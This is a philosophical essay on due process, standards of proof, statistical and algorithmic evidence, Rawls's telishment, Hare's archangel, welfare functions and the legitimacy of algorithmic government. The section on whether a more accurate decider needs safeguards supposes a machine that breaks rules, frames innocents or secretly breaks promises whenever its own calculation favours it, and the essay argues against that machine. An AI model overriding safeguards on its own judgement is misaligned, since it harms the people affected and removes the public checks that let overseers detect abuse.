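The philosopher Antony Duff objects to treating trials only as a way of finding out who is guilty. In *Trials and Punishments* (1986), he argues that a trial calls the defendant to answer a charge and, if the court finds it proved, to accept blame for the act. The court addresses the defendant as someone who can understand the accusation, dispute it and judge the verdict independently.

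Duff's example is a defendant who is too mentally ill to follow the proceedings. The evidence against her may be overwhelming, and trying her might be the quickest way to establish the facts, but courts refuse to try people who are unfit to plead. Duff thinks this is because a trial in which the defendant cannot answer the charge would not really be a trial.

Duff's account also explains why an accurate secret tribunal would wrong even the guilty. Suppose a machine could identify burglars from police data without error, and the state imprisoned them without a hearing. To object, a welfarist would have to find a harm, such as public fear or resentment. Duff would object even if there were none, because the state would be managing these people rather than holding them responsible. This is a good argument for giving the accused notice, a hearing and reasons for the decision, but a court cannot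 use it to decide how strong the proof must be.

### The gatecrashers

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised an example that tests whether a high probability is enough to hold someone liable. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but 501 of them got in without paying, and there are no tickets or receipts. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. It is more likely than not that this man did not pay, with a probability of 0.501, so the organiser seems entitled to win.

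He could then win against every other spectator in the same way. If admission costs $10, he would collect $10,000 in court on top of the $4,990 he took at the gate, and 499 honest people would pay twice.

If gatecrashing were a crime and only 30 of the thousand spectators had paid, each spectator would be 97 per cent likely to be guilty. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, notes that lawyers commonly equate proof beyond reasonable doubt with a probability above 0.9 or 0.95, although most courts forbid prosecutors to put a number on it. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the court should convict anyone whose probability of guilt is above 0.91, which here means all thousand people. The 30 false convictions would be as bad as 300 false acquittals, while acquitting everybody would produce 970. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a court should convict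 a man simply because he was in the crowd.

Laurence Tribe's "Trial by Mathematics" (1971), a response to a proposal to teach jurors a formula for updating probabilities, gives several reasons for keeping such calculations out of court. Jurors would have to estimate the chance of guilt before hearing the main evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Exact figures may also lead them to neglect things that are hard to measure, such as whether a witness seems honest. And a jury that convicts on a stated 97 per cent probability of guilt openly accepts a 3 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent. Tribe thought it important that courts should not announce that they accept such a risk. A sceptic would answer that leaving the number unstated does not reduce the risk.

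Judith Jarvis Thomson argues in "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986) that statistical evidence lacks a causal link to what the defendant did. A witness who says that the defendant climbed the fence probably says so because he did climb it. The number of people who paid has no such connection with his conduct. If a court convicts him on that number and he is guilty, the verdict is correct only by luck.

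In "Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge" (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher call evidence sensitive if the court would probably have reached a different finding had the facts been different. Allen and Stein's bus statistics fail this test, and so do the crowd figures. Enoch and his colleagues argue that the law should care about sensitivity because of incentives, since nobody at the gate has any legal reason to pay if a court will convict everybody in the crowd.

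A welfarist can also accept that explanation of what is wrong with convicting the crowd. In Kaplow's example of random parking tickets, drivers stopped paying for the same reason. The gatecrasher case is therefore weaker evidence for rights than the sheriff case.

But rejecting the statistics can mean punishing more innocent people. If eyewitness cases are right 91 per cent of the time, a court that convicts 1,000 people on eyewitness evidence punishes 90 innocent ones, compared with 30 if it convicts 1,000 on the crowd figures. The court owes those 90 people some explanation for rejecting the more accurate evidence.

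Cheng thinks the puzzle comes from treating the civil standard of proof as a fixed probability. Like Allen and Stein, he argues that courts compare the two sides' stories. The number of people who paid fits "he paid" as well as it fits "he climbed the fence", so it supports neither. Cheng acknowledges that courts that work this way neglect background odds, which may make them less accurate.

He also discusses an older problem with fixed probabilities. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove negligence, causation and injury, and each is 60 per cent likely. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 22 per cent. For a crime with three independent elements, each 95 per cent likely, the chance that all are true is about 86 per cent. A welfare maximiser is therefore sometimes more cautious than a court. If both used a 0.91 threshold, a court that applied it to each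 element would convict, while a maximiser that applied it to the whole charge would acquit.

### Would an accurate AI prediction be different?

Two AI systems could each be right about gatecrashers 99 per cent of the time. One uses a spectator's age, address and criminal record. The other compares his face with camera footage of the fence. If he had paid, the first system would give the same answer, because his age, address and record would be the same. The second would probably give a different answer, because he would not be in the footage.

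The face-matching system is much closer to a witness. A DNA match is similar, because although an expert may report it as a probability, the defendant left the sample by being there. Thomson's test and the sensitivity test therefore do not rule out all AI evidence. Both concern what the system's answer depends on, which can't be learned from its accuracy rate. A system that used both the footage and the man's criminal record might report a strong match mainly because of the record. To find out, someone would have to change each input and see whether the answer changed.

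Greater accuracy would not remove the incentive problem. Suppose courts convicted people on the first system's predictions. Someone whose age, address and record fitted the system's profile would face conviction whether he paid or not, so the threat of conviction would give him no reason to pay rather than climb the fence. As more people reasoned this way, the system would appear more accurate.

Predictions of future crime are even further from a witness's evidence, because an act that has not happened cannot have caused any evidence. Sommerer (2018), in *The presumption of innocence's Janus head in data driven government*, wants to extend the presumption of innocence to such predictions. She points to COMPAS, an American risk score used in bail decisions, which labels people "high risk" when they have an 8 per cent chance of arrest for a violent crime. A judge who sees only the label may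 treat 100 such people as dangerous, although 92 of them would not be arrested for a violent crime. Sommerer calls for a uniform standard of certainty before a score can lead to detention. She accepts that this standard might be lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, but thinks it would certainly be higher than 8 per cent.

Sommerer goes too far in calling a mistaken "high risk" label the same kind of error as a false conviction. An estimate that someone has an 8 per cent chance of arrest can be correct even if that person is never arrested, whereas a guilty verdict on an innocent person is false. Her argument applies better to detention, because detaining 100 people with that risk takes away the liberty of all 100, including those who would never have been arrested. She also recalls German theories of the 1930s and 1940s, popular under the Nazis, that based guilt on a person's character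 and past life instead of a particular act. She suggests that the vagueness of these theories suits autocratic rule.

### Every court convicts innocent people

Any criminal justice system that convicts people will convict some who are innocent. If 1 per cent of convictions are mistaken, a country with 50,000 convictions a year punishes 500 innocent people. Its officials know roughly how many there will be, but not who. The only way to prevent all of these mistakes is to stop convicting people, and an absolute right not to be convicted if innocent seems to require that.

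Dworkin points out that juries of 25 might be slightly more accurate than juries of 12 but would cost much more. If convicting an innocent person by accident were as bad as framing one, he argues, the state would have to pay for the larger juries, and it could never build a road while the money might prevent one more wrongful conviction.

One reply is that intending a harm differs from foreseeing it. The sheriff needs the innocent man to be convicted in order to stop the riot. A court only foresees that some of its verdicts will be wrong, and would acquit any defendant it discovered to be innocent. This explains why framing an innocent man is worse than convicting one by mistake. It also explains what is wrong with the welfarist court whose threshold fell to zero, which would imprison a dangerous man even if it learned that he had not committed the burglary. But the distinction does little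 to limit carelessness, because a court that convicted everyone who was 60 per cent likely to be guilty would not intend its mistakes either.

Dworkin replies that no political decision may deliberately impose a much greater risk of moral harm on one citizen than on another. If the state fixes a rule of evidence in advance, and everyone is equally likely to face a false accusation and to benefit from the savings, the rule treats them as equals. Applying it later to a particular defendant is not a new decision against him, but framing someone is, and it remains unfair even if the state chooses the victim by lot.

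This is a strong argument against setting a different standard of proof for each defendant. A court that required a 0.91 probability of guilt for a man with no record and 0.40 for a man with a high risk score would deliberately give the second man less protection from injustice. The argument is weaker as a defence of actual courts. Dworkin admits that people are never equally likely to face accusation, and he accepts this unless the difference is large for particular individuals or the rules discriminate against a distinct group. Young men in heavily policed districts may well be such a group. The risk of wrongful conviction can also be equal but too high, since a country could set the standard of proof at a 60 per cent probability of guilt for everyone.

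For that reason Dworkin also defends a right to a certain kind of procedure, but not to a correct result. Defendants have a right to procedures that give proper weight to the moral harm of a false conviction, and a second right to have that harm given the same weight as in the rest of the law. Deciding cases by coin toss would violate the first right. Cutting juries from twelve to six in serious cases, where the verdict must be unanimous, would violate the second, because it would remove much of a protection that the law has long treated as central. Neither right entitles anyone to the most accurate trial possible. An innocent person convicted after a proper trial still suffers an injustice, but he has received the procedure the state owed him.

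This answers the objection, but it means that Dworkin, like the welfarist, accepts a calculation, though they disagree about what goes into it. Dworkin describes the proper weight as something that enters "the calculations that fix the risk", and where reasonable people disagree about that weight, he would usually let a majority decide. He keeps a flat ban on framing innocent people, but for honest mistakes his right sets a minimum level of protection, and the state has to weigh something to find that level.

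### Does Nozick concede the point?

Nozick seems to go further towards the welfarists, because he would choose the legal system that minimises the unearned harm a person can expect from criminals and courts combined. Like Kaplow, he weighs mistaken acquittals as well as mistaken convictions. He thereby concedes that an innocent person's right not to be punished cannot by itself set the standard of proof.

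But Nozick's test differs from a welfare calculation in two ways. It counts only undeserved harm, which excludes a guilty man's suffering in prison, and it applies to each person's risks separately instead of adding them up across people. Suppose a false conviction is ten times as bad as being the victim of a crime, and a town is considering a laxer standard of proof. The table gives invented yearly risks per 10,000 people.

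| Resident | Standard | Victims of crime | False convictions | Expected unearned harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average district | Strict | 100 | 1 | 110 |
| Average district | Lax | 70 | 3 | 100 |
| Heavily policed district | Strict | 100 | 5 | 150 |
| Heavily policed district | Lax | 70 | 15 | 220 |

The laxer standard makes the average resident safer but puts the resident of the heavily policed district in more danger. A welfarist would add up the harm across the town and might choose the laxer standard if the average district were large enough. Nozick's test gives the two residents different answers and provides no way to choose between them.

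The test also cannot replace Nozick's side constraints. In a town of 10,000 people, a riot that kills 200 gives each resident a 1 in 50 chance of dying. If the sheriff instead chose a scapegoat by lot, the chance would be 1 in 10,000. Every resident could therefore reduce their own expected harm by letting sheriffs secretly frame people, provided that the secret held and officials did not abuse the power. Nozick needs the side constraint to forbid this practice. In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), Rawls doubted that an institution with such a power would be useful at all.

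## The rule-based welfarist case: due process as the policy with the best results

Rule-based welfarists think that a government usually serves well-being best by refusing to recalculate in each case. John Stuart Mill defended rights this way in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wrote that to have a right is to have something that "society ought to defend me in the possession of", and that the only reason he could give for this was general utility. Rights protect security, he argued, and people who lack security cannot count on keeping anything else. Mill added that breaking a rule may do good in one case, but a sensible person remembers that such acts would do harm if people generally did them.

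Mill still allowed exceptions to rights. He thought that to save a life, it may be a duty to steal medicine, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and force him to treat the patient. If a right gives way whenever enough is at stake, it matters a great deal who decides when that is.

### Punishment and telishment

*Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) centres on that question. The essay defends utilitarianism, which Rawls later rejected, against the charge that it permits punishing the innocent. He imagined a boy asking his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. When the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father says that it protects good people from bad ones. Rawls assigned these two kinds of reason to different offices. A legislator designs the penal system for its future benefits, while a judge within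 it asks only whether the defendant broke the law.

The philosopher E. F. Carritt objected that a utilitarian would hang an innocent man during a wave of cruel crimes if the state could make everyone believe he was guilty. Rawls replied that Carritt never said who would decide this, or by what authority. He then described the institution that the example seems to need and called it "telishment". Under telishment, senior judges may arrange the conviction of an innocent man whenever they think it would benefit society, but only during a wave of similar offences and after consulting the police chief, the justice minister and a group of legislators. Rawls thought it very unlikely that anyone could justify this institution by its results.

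Rawls's argument works best against a power that the law openly grants. A sheriff who frames someone in secret has no such power. Rawls gives good reasons for never granting it, but they do not explain why it would be wrong for the sheriff to frame someone once, without permission, when doing so would save lives.

### How safeguards pay for themselves

Strict procedure can improve results by restraining officials, maintaining public confidence, making punishment depend on guilt, and letting an opponent correct mistakes.

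An official who may convict people for the good of society needs only a forecast to justify himself, and nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. If he may convict only for a listed offence proved at trial, he has to produce evidence that others can examine. This restraint can be worth having even though it prevents some convictions that would do good. Suppose sheriffs feel sure in 100 cases that framing an innocent man would prevent a deadly riot. In 10 cases they are right, and each framing saves six lives and takes one, a net gain of five. In the other 90 there would have been no riot, so an innocent man dies and nobody is saved. Allowing all 100 framings gains 50 lives and loses 90, so a flat ban is better.

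Telishment weakens public confidence because people cannot tell whether a convict is guilty. Rawls wrote that they would not know whether to feel sorry for him and would wonder whether they might be next. If a country convicts 1,000 guilty people a year and telishes five innocent ones, those five cases cast doubt on all 1,005 verdicts.

This supports honest courts more strongly than it supports a strict standard of proof. Justice Brennan assumed in *Winship* that ordinary people want near certainty before a conviction. But *Error Aversions and Due Process*, which reports national surveys of more than 12,000 people, found that most Americans consider false acquittals and false convictions equally bad. If the two errors are equally bad, the welfarist formula requires only a 0.50 probability of guilt to convict. Courts that insist on near certainty might therefore lose some people's confidence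 by acquitting defendants who are probably guilty.

Telishment also weakens deterrence, as random parking tickets do, because obeying the law protects people less from punishment. Suppose an offence carries ten years in prison, and offenders have a 40 per cent chance of conviction while innocent people have a 1 per cent chance. Obeying the law then saves a person 3.9 expected years in prison. If telishment raises the innocent person's risk to 11 per cent, obeying saves only 2.9. Rawls compared punishing the innocent to a price system in which prices change at random and buyers learn the price only after agreeing to buy. But people respond to the risks they know about. If nobody suspected that innocent people were being framed, the public would see more convictions and might think that criminals were more likely to get caught, so crime could fall, as Carritt supposed.

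Letting defendants contest the case against them corrects errors because they often know things that the police do not, such as where they were that night, and have the strongest reason to look for holes in the case. Suppose that, based on the police files, each of 100 defendants is 95 per cent likely to be guilty, so about five are innocent. Convicting them all on the files would produce five errors. If hearings allow defence lawyers to clear three of the innocent defendants but also to mislead the court into freeing two guilty ones, the total falls to four. Expense aside, the hearings are worth having even if both kinds of error are equally bad. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the total harm falls from 50 to 22.

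A hearing can make courts more accurate overall, whereas a strict standard of proof gives up some accuracy to protect innocent people. Someone could therefore reject Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and still want every defendant to have a lawyer.

### Epps and his critics

In *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* (2016), Daniel Epps answered his critics and restated the side effects he had attributed to the principle in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*. If legislatures make up for strict standards of proof with longer sentences, the innocent people whom courts still convict serve them too. They may also face more hostility after their release, because the public believes that courts hardly ever convict the innocent. Voters who believe this have little reason to care how the system treats defendants,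 since they do not expect to become defendants themselves.

Bronsteen and Masur (2015), in *The Overlooked Benefits of the Blackstone Principle*, questioned the size of these harms. They drew on psychological research suggesting that being convicted at all affects a person's well-being much more than the length of the sentence does. Some invented figures, which express the harm of being convicted, apart from the sentence, as an equivalent number of years in prison, show why this matters.

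| System | Innocent people convicted | Sentence (years) | Harm of conviction itself | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax proof | 10 | 5 | 10 | 150 |
| Strict proof | 5 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Strict proof, more stigma | 5 | 10 | 20 | 150 |

Strict proof is clearly better once the harm of conviction itself is included. If only prison time counts, it seems to gain innocent people nothing, because both systems impose 50 years of prison on them. Epps replied that the harm of conviction is not fixed, because a conviction carries more stigma where people think courts rarely make mistakes. In the table, however, the stigma has to double before it cancels the benefit of strict proof.

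Joel Johnson, in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, accepted that the principle should be judged by its effects on the whole system. But he argued that many of the pressures Epps describes, on police, prosecutors, legislators and voters, would exist without the principle. He also thought that abandoning it would increase inequality, because prosecutors would bring more borderline cases, which private lawyers could handle but overworked public defenders could not. Epps answered that prosecutors may already avoid winnable cases against people with expensive lawyers, so a lower standard of proof could bring more rich defendants to court. It would also bring in more poor ones, and he admitted that he did not know which effect would be larger.

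A third critic, Laura Appleman, stressed that in a criminal case the accused faces the state and can lose their liberty or life. Epps replied that severe punishment does not by itself require strict proof, because the state could instead punish more people more leniently.

Epps eventually conceded that his analysis was incomplete and one-sided, that it had not shown that the principle harms innocent defendants overall, and that changing the law would be premature. He still maintained that a judgement about one verdict cannot settle how to design a whole system, even if a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal. He seems right, and his point also applies to a rule-based welfarist who defends strict proof by its results. That defence needs evidence about those results, which nobody in this exchange has measured.

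### Hare's archangel

Much of this defence of procedure depends on human weakness, a dependence the philosopher R. M. Hare made explicit in *Moral Conflicts* (1978). He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person works out what would be best for everyone affected by an act, putting themselves in each person's position in turn. At the intuitive level, they follow simple principles such as "do not lie" and feel guilty when they break them. Hare thought people need these principles because they cannot learn very complicated ones, often have no time to calculate, and tend to "cook" their calculations to suit themselves.

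Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge, superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses. The archangel sees at once what would be best in any situation and needs no principles. Hare contrasted it with the "prole", a name borrowed from George Orwell, who cannot think critically and has to get his principles from other people. He thought that everyone is partly like each of them, and that the best principles are those that lead people to act most nearly as an archangel would.

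Hare compared adopting a principle with deciding to always wear a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, it makes sense to always wear one. He thought philosophers who use the sheriff case against utilitarianism make the same mistake as a driver who refuses to wear a belt because of the 5 per cent. People recoil from framing an innocent person because they have learned a principle that works well in ordinary life, and Hare was glad they had.

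Bernard Williams objected that a judge who finds it unthinkable to convict an innocent man cannot at the same time see that reaction as a mere device for raising total well-being. Hare answered that people can hold both attitudes, just as a military commander can think about tactics, the principles of war and victory all at once. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* points out that this comparison suits rules of thumb, which people drop when they stop being useful. Rawls's division of labour handles the problem better, because the legislator does the calculating and the judge has no authority to do it again.

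### Would a more accurate decider need safeguards?

A car that could tell in advance which kind of crash was coming should release the belt in the 5 per cent where it does harm. The same reasoning threatens due process if an AI system comes close to being an archangel:

1. The only reason to follow a safeguard is that doing so has better results than letting officials judge each case.
2. In some cases, breaking the safeguard would have better results.
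3. Officials should follow it even in those cases only because ignorance, haste or bias prevents them from telling which cases they are.
4. A sufficiently well-informed and impartial machine could tell.
5. The machine should therefore break the safeguard in those cases.

A machine would not need to be nearly perfect for its exceptions to do more good than harm. In the example of the 100 framings, each correct one saves a net five lives and each mistaken one loses one, so the framings save lives overall if more than one in six is correct. The sheriffs were right 10 times, which was too few. A machine that was right 20 times would gain 100 lives and lose 80.

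Greater accuracy about guilt, on the other hand, makes strict proof easier to justify. If a machine could put every defendant's probability of guilt at either 99 per cent or 1 per cent, a threshold of 0.91 would produce the same verdicts as one of 0.50, and very few guilty people would go free. The danger to innocent people comes from a machine that is good at forecasting consequences, because it might identify a man as innocent and still calculate that convicting him would do good.

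The weak point is the word "only" in step 3, since safeguards have purposes besides making up for an official's ignorance. One is to let other people predict what the state will do. Suppose a prosecutor promises a gang member immunity in return for testimony worth 100 to the public. After she testifies, imprisoning her anyway would prevent crimes worth 10. If the prosecutor is a machine that chooses each act separately and counts only the effects within this case, it breaks the promise, and future witnesses keep quiet. A better machine would take their silence into account and keep its promises whenever others might find out. But witnesses who understood how it worked would know that it would break a promise if it could do so secretly, and some would still refuse to testify. Rawls made a similar point about promises in general, that someone who makes a promise gives up the right to decide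 later, on the merits, whether to keep it, so that other people can plan.

This reply holds even if the machine's forecasts are nearly perfect, because people still adapt to a policy they know about. They also need to understand the policy, and a shopkeeper could not learn a rule with ten thousand exceptions, even if a machine could follow it. For Hare, such a rule would amount to judging each act separately. The reply supports a machine bound by public rules, though the best rules might differ from those that courts follow now. The reply does not protect against an exception that nobody ever suspects.

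However accurate a machine is, the people who set its objective can abuse it. Suppose that detaining 100 peaceful protesters would harm each of them by 10, or 1,000 in total, and benefit everyone else by 600. A machine that counts everyone equally leaves them alone. If a minister secretly halves the weight it gives to protesters' well-being, their loss counts as only 500 and it detains them. Its forecasts are perfect in both cases. The danger grows with accuracy, because a more capable machine pursues a corrupt objective more effectively. Rawls asked what check there would be on the officials who carried out telishment, and the same question applies to this minister. Public trials with defence lawyers and published reasons give outsiders a chance to notice that people are going to prison without evidence of a crime.

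A machine also needs a measure of welfare, and people can manipulate that measure. If the target is recorded crime, a police chief can improve the figures by not recording thefts. Perfect predictions of recorded crime would not help, because the records would no longer reflect the harm. This objection applies to any system that learns about well-being from data supplied by people with a stake in the result, which probably includes any system a government could use. It would not apply to a true archangel, who knows how well people's lives are going without relying on records.

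The remaining reply is that rules exist to check people who are confident in their own accuracy. Hare warned that those who play the archangel without the powers for it risk becoming fallen archangels. The sheriffs in the example were sure all 100 times and wrong 90 times. A rule that let them frame people when they felt sure would not have restrained them, and a machine's confidence is no better evidence of accuracy than theirs was.

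Near-perfect accuracy would defeat this objection if other people could verify it, as they sometimes could for questions of guilt. If investigators checked 300 comparable verdicts against later DNA evidence and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent. They could not run the same test on framings meant to prevent riots, because once the innocent man is dead and the town is quiet, nobody can observe whether sparing him would have led to a riot. Good results on ordinary verdicts would be little evidence of the machine's accuracy in these cases, so a rule-based welfarist would still have reason to forbid the exceptions.

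## The democratic case: who may decide what counts as welfare

Rule-based welfarists want the rules with the best results, so they need a way to rank results, as does any machine that sets taxes, hospital budgets or planning laws. Economists call such a ranking a welfare function. It turns a forecast of how well everyone would fare under a policy into a single score. Before a computer can calculate that score, someone has to decide whose well-being counts, how to measure it, and how to weigh gains to some people against losses to others.

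Each of these choices can reverse a decision. A flood barrier that costs today's taxpayers more than it saves them may be worth building if people born in 2100 count equally. A factory with night shifts raises incomes but disrupts sleep, so it may score well on income and badly on life satisfaction. Even a technical definition can contain a moral judgement. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) proposes judging automated decisions by the welfare they produce. It measures a person's benefit by comparing the outcome the system predicts for that person with the true or deserved one. If the system sets salaries, somebody must decide what each person deserves before calculating the benefit.

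### One set of forecasts, three best policies

Suppose a health ministry can afford only one of three plans. An AI system forecasts the average well-being, from 0 to 100, that each plan would produce in three regions with equal populations. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Poor region | Middle region | Rich region | Total | Sum of square roots | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital | 1 | 49 | 81 | **131** | 17 | 1 |
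| Mixed plan | 16 | 36 | 64 | 116 | **18** | 16 |
| Rural clinics | 25 | 25 | 36 | 86 | 16 | **25** |

A ministry that adds up well-being builds the city hospital. One that takes the square root of each region's well-being before adding gives priority to the worst off, because a gain then counts for more when people have little. Compared with the hospital, the mixed plan raises the poor region from 1 to 16, which adds 3 to the score, and lowers the rich region from 81 to 64, which subtracts only 1, so this ministry chooses the mixed plan. A ministry that looks only at the worst-off region opens the rural clinics. All three ministries already agree on the forecasts, so better forecasts would not settle which plan to choose.

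These rules belong to one family, which Heidari and colleagues take from welfare economics. Each rule raises every person's benefit to a power α and adds up the results. When α is 1, the result is the total benefit, and when α is one half, it is the sum of the square roots. α can also be negative, in which case the sum is given a minus sign so that larger benefits still produce a higher score. As α falls without limit, only the worst-off person matters.

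Heidari and colleagues give an example in which one system gives five people 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The second raises the total from 4 to 5, while one person loses 2.5 per cent. They think the second is clearly better. A rule that looks only at the worst-off person rejects it, but the formula rejects it only if α is below about −64. Someone can therefore care a great deal about the worst off and still choose the second system. Before a machine can give priority to the worst off, somebody has to decide how much priority they should get.

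Philosophers have tried to decide how much priority to give the worse off by asking what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who in the society they will be. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise total welfare, and Rawls thought they would put the worst off first. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, explain why the thought experiment gives both answers. A chooser who does not mind risk maximises the total, one who dislikes risk gives some priority to the worse off, and one who dislikes it without limit considers only the worst off. The veil thus replaces a question about fairness with one about how much risk people ought to accept, and people disagree about that too.

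Engineers often instead require a system to treat groups alike statistically. Liang and Lu show that this can conflict with welfare. Suppose that two groups are the same size, that 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second need a treatment, and that doctors can see only which group a patient belongs to. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second gives 80 per cent of patients the right decision, but leaves everyone in the second group who needs treatment without it. A common fairness rule, equalised odds, requires that patients who need treatment have the same chance of getting it whichever group they belong to, and likewise for those who don't need it. Here, that forces doctors to treat both groups at the same rate, and only 50 per cent of patients get the right decision. Liang and Lu prove that none of four standard fairness rules of this type agrees with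 a welfare function in every population.

### Why a vote might bind the people who lose it

Proceduralists about democracy hold that choices like these bind people only if they come from a procedure that treats those people as equals. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people who live together need common laws even though they will keep disagreeing about justice. Everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour the interests they know best, usually their own. An official who imposes her favourite welfare function asks everyone else to trust that she has understood their lives as well as her own. An equal vote lets each person see that their judgement counts for as much as anyone's, and someone who defies the result puts their own judgement above everyone else's.

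David Estlund makes a related point in *Democratic Authority* (2008) when he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but this gives her no right to choose his food. Estlund thinks a procedure must be more than fair, because tossing a coin treats everyone equally but nobody wants to make laws that way. It must also do better than chance and be acceptable to people with any reasonable point of view. In his view democracy can pass this test, while rule by the wise fails because reasonable people can dispute who the wise are.

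Instrumentalists reply that rule is justified by its results. Richard Arneson, in "Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy" (2003), treats a vote as a small share of power over other people. He denies that anyone has a basic right to such power, and concludes that democracy deserves support only if it produces better results than the alternatives. Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) compares voters with jurors. A defendant could fairly object to being bound by the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence or did not understand it. Brennan thinks people can object to the decisions of an ignorant electorate for the same reason.

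A machine could carry out one of Brennan's proposals. Voters would say what they want and take a test of basic political knowledge, and a statistical model would estimate what the same public would want if it were better informed. Somebody would still have to write the test and decide which differences between informed and uninformed voters come from knowledge and not from wealth or education, even though the method seems to correct voters' facts and leave their values alone.

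The health plans pose a problem for both sides. An instrumentalist who wants to appoint whoever gets the best results cannot tell which ministry that is until someone has chosen whether to judge the plans by the total, the square roots or the lowest score. Arneson could answer that one of these standards is correct despite the disagreement. Even if he is right, a government would have to act on someone's opinion about which one is correct.

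Proceduralists must accept the result of a vote. If each region backs the plan that is best for it, the middle and rich regions both choose the city hospital, and the poor region ends up with 1 out of 100. Christiano argues that a majority may not take away a minority's vote or basic liberties, because the majority's own authority rests on the equality that these protect. People also disagree about whether a minimum of health care should have the same protection. A vote can't settle everything, because someone has to choose the voting rule first. A rule requiring every region's consent would have blocked the hospital.

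The proceduralist case still seems stronger for choosing a welfare function, but not for making forecasts. Nobody can run a trial to find out whether a gain to a poor region should count double. But a good model's forecast of how many patients a clinic would treat deserves more weight than a vote on the question.

### The threat of algocracy

Even if voters choose the welfare function, they may lose track of how a machine applies it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape how people can take part in them. Officials may still sign every decision in such a government, since he doesn't mean that a machine has seized power.

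Danaher models his argument on one that Estlund discussed and rejected. If good results make a government legitimate, and some people are better at recognising good results, it seems that those people should rule. Estlund called this "epistocracy", rule by those who know. Danaher thinks that people may come to defer to algorithms for the same reason, because they are faster and more accurate. His argument against this has two premises:

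1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do either.

Danaher concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is room, so that books may sit next to kitchenware. Everyone understands that the purpose is to save space, but no worker could find anything without the software's directions. He fears that public administration could come to depend on software in the same way.

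Danaher argues that a state which coerces people as equals must let them examine the factors it relies on, though not every line of code. A sceptic might say that the warehouse workers know enough, and that people need only know that a tax agency's system picks out likely tax evaders, not how it does so. Designing simpler systems would help, but trade secrets, machine learning and the habit of building each program on top of others make that harder. Another sceptic might say that programmers hold the real power, but Danaher replies that this only brings back the problem of rule by experts.

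Danaher does not recommend dismantling these systems. Algorithms can help an understaffed agency collect taxes that pay for public services, and a carefully built one might be less biased than the officials it replaces. He judges procedures partly by their results, so he must weigh a loss of understanding against such gains. He also finds no easy remedy. Human reviewers would depend on experts to tell them what the system had done. Personal AI assistants might explain official decisions to citizens, but citizens would then be trusting a second system they didn't understand. He points to chess teams of humans and computers, in which a top player could be a handicap because of a habit of second-guessing the machine.

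Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it results in officials breaching duties they owe the public or violating people's rights. An algorithm does not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov thinks standards designed for human rulers apply to it with less force and its critics need new arguments.

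Danaher's objection applies more strongly to a hypothetical machine that governs alone than to any system in use. A minister who installs a system that nobody can explain still owes the public an account of it, so the objection can be put to the minister.

### Lazar on the duty to explain

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar bases that duty on the nature of power. He asks what power is used for, how it is used, and by whom. A benevolent dictator may use power for good ends, but he fails on the other two questions if no rules limit him and nobody has authorised him. His subjects then have good reason to overthrow him, however well he governs. Lazar therefore rejects Arneson's view.

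His main claim is that a government cannot pass the second and third tests in secret. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record of it. The next day one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. She can't prove that she is a constable, so the passer-by has no more reason to obey her than anyone else. The town has failed to give the constables authority, because nobody can tell that they were appointed. Lazar concludes that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them are following the rules and have authority to govern. Citizens can do this only if the powerful can explain their decisions.

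This means the explanation is owed to the whole political community as well as to the person affected. Suppose a system wrongly bypasses the rules but gives a claimant the benefit she deserves. She may have no complaint, but in Lazar's view everyone else does, because they have a collective right to decide how officials use power. He compares a community that follows a model it cannot understand with a man who bases every decision on his horoscope and happens to do well. The man gets what he wants, but he has less control over his life than someone who understands why the same choices were right.

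Many people would choose a drug that works over one that doctors can explain, but Lazar argues against applying the same preference to government. Medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that doctors and patients share. Government by algorithm often lacks all three. If a judge detains someone because a risk score predicts rearrest, nobody can find out what that person would have done if released.

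This reply is weaker for policies that a government can test. A ministry could open clinics in randomly chosen towns and compare those towns with others. Such a trial can show that clinics raise life satisfaction even if nobody knows why, but it can't show that life satisfaction was the right goal.

Critics also point out that human officials are opaque and often invent reasons for a decision after making it. Lazar thinks this objection overlooks what citizens need to know. An agency can show which rule it applied, what evidence it used and who had authority to decide without revealing what its officials were thinking. It can show the same things when it uses a computer system, without explaining the model's mathematics. Some critics worry that people will exploit a system once they know how it works. Lazar answers that the government can explain it to elected representatives in private.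 This is a real concession, because the public must then trust those representatives.

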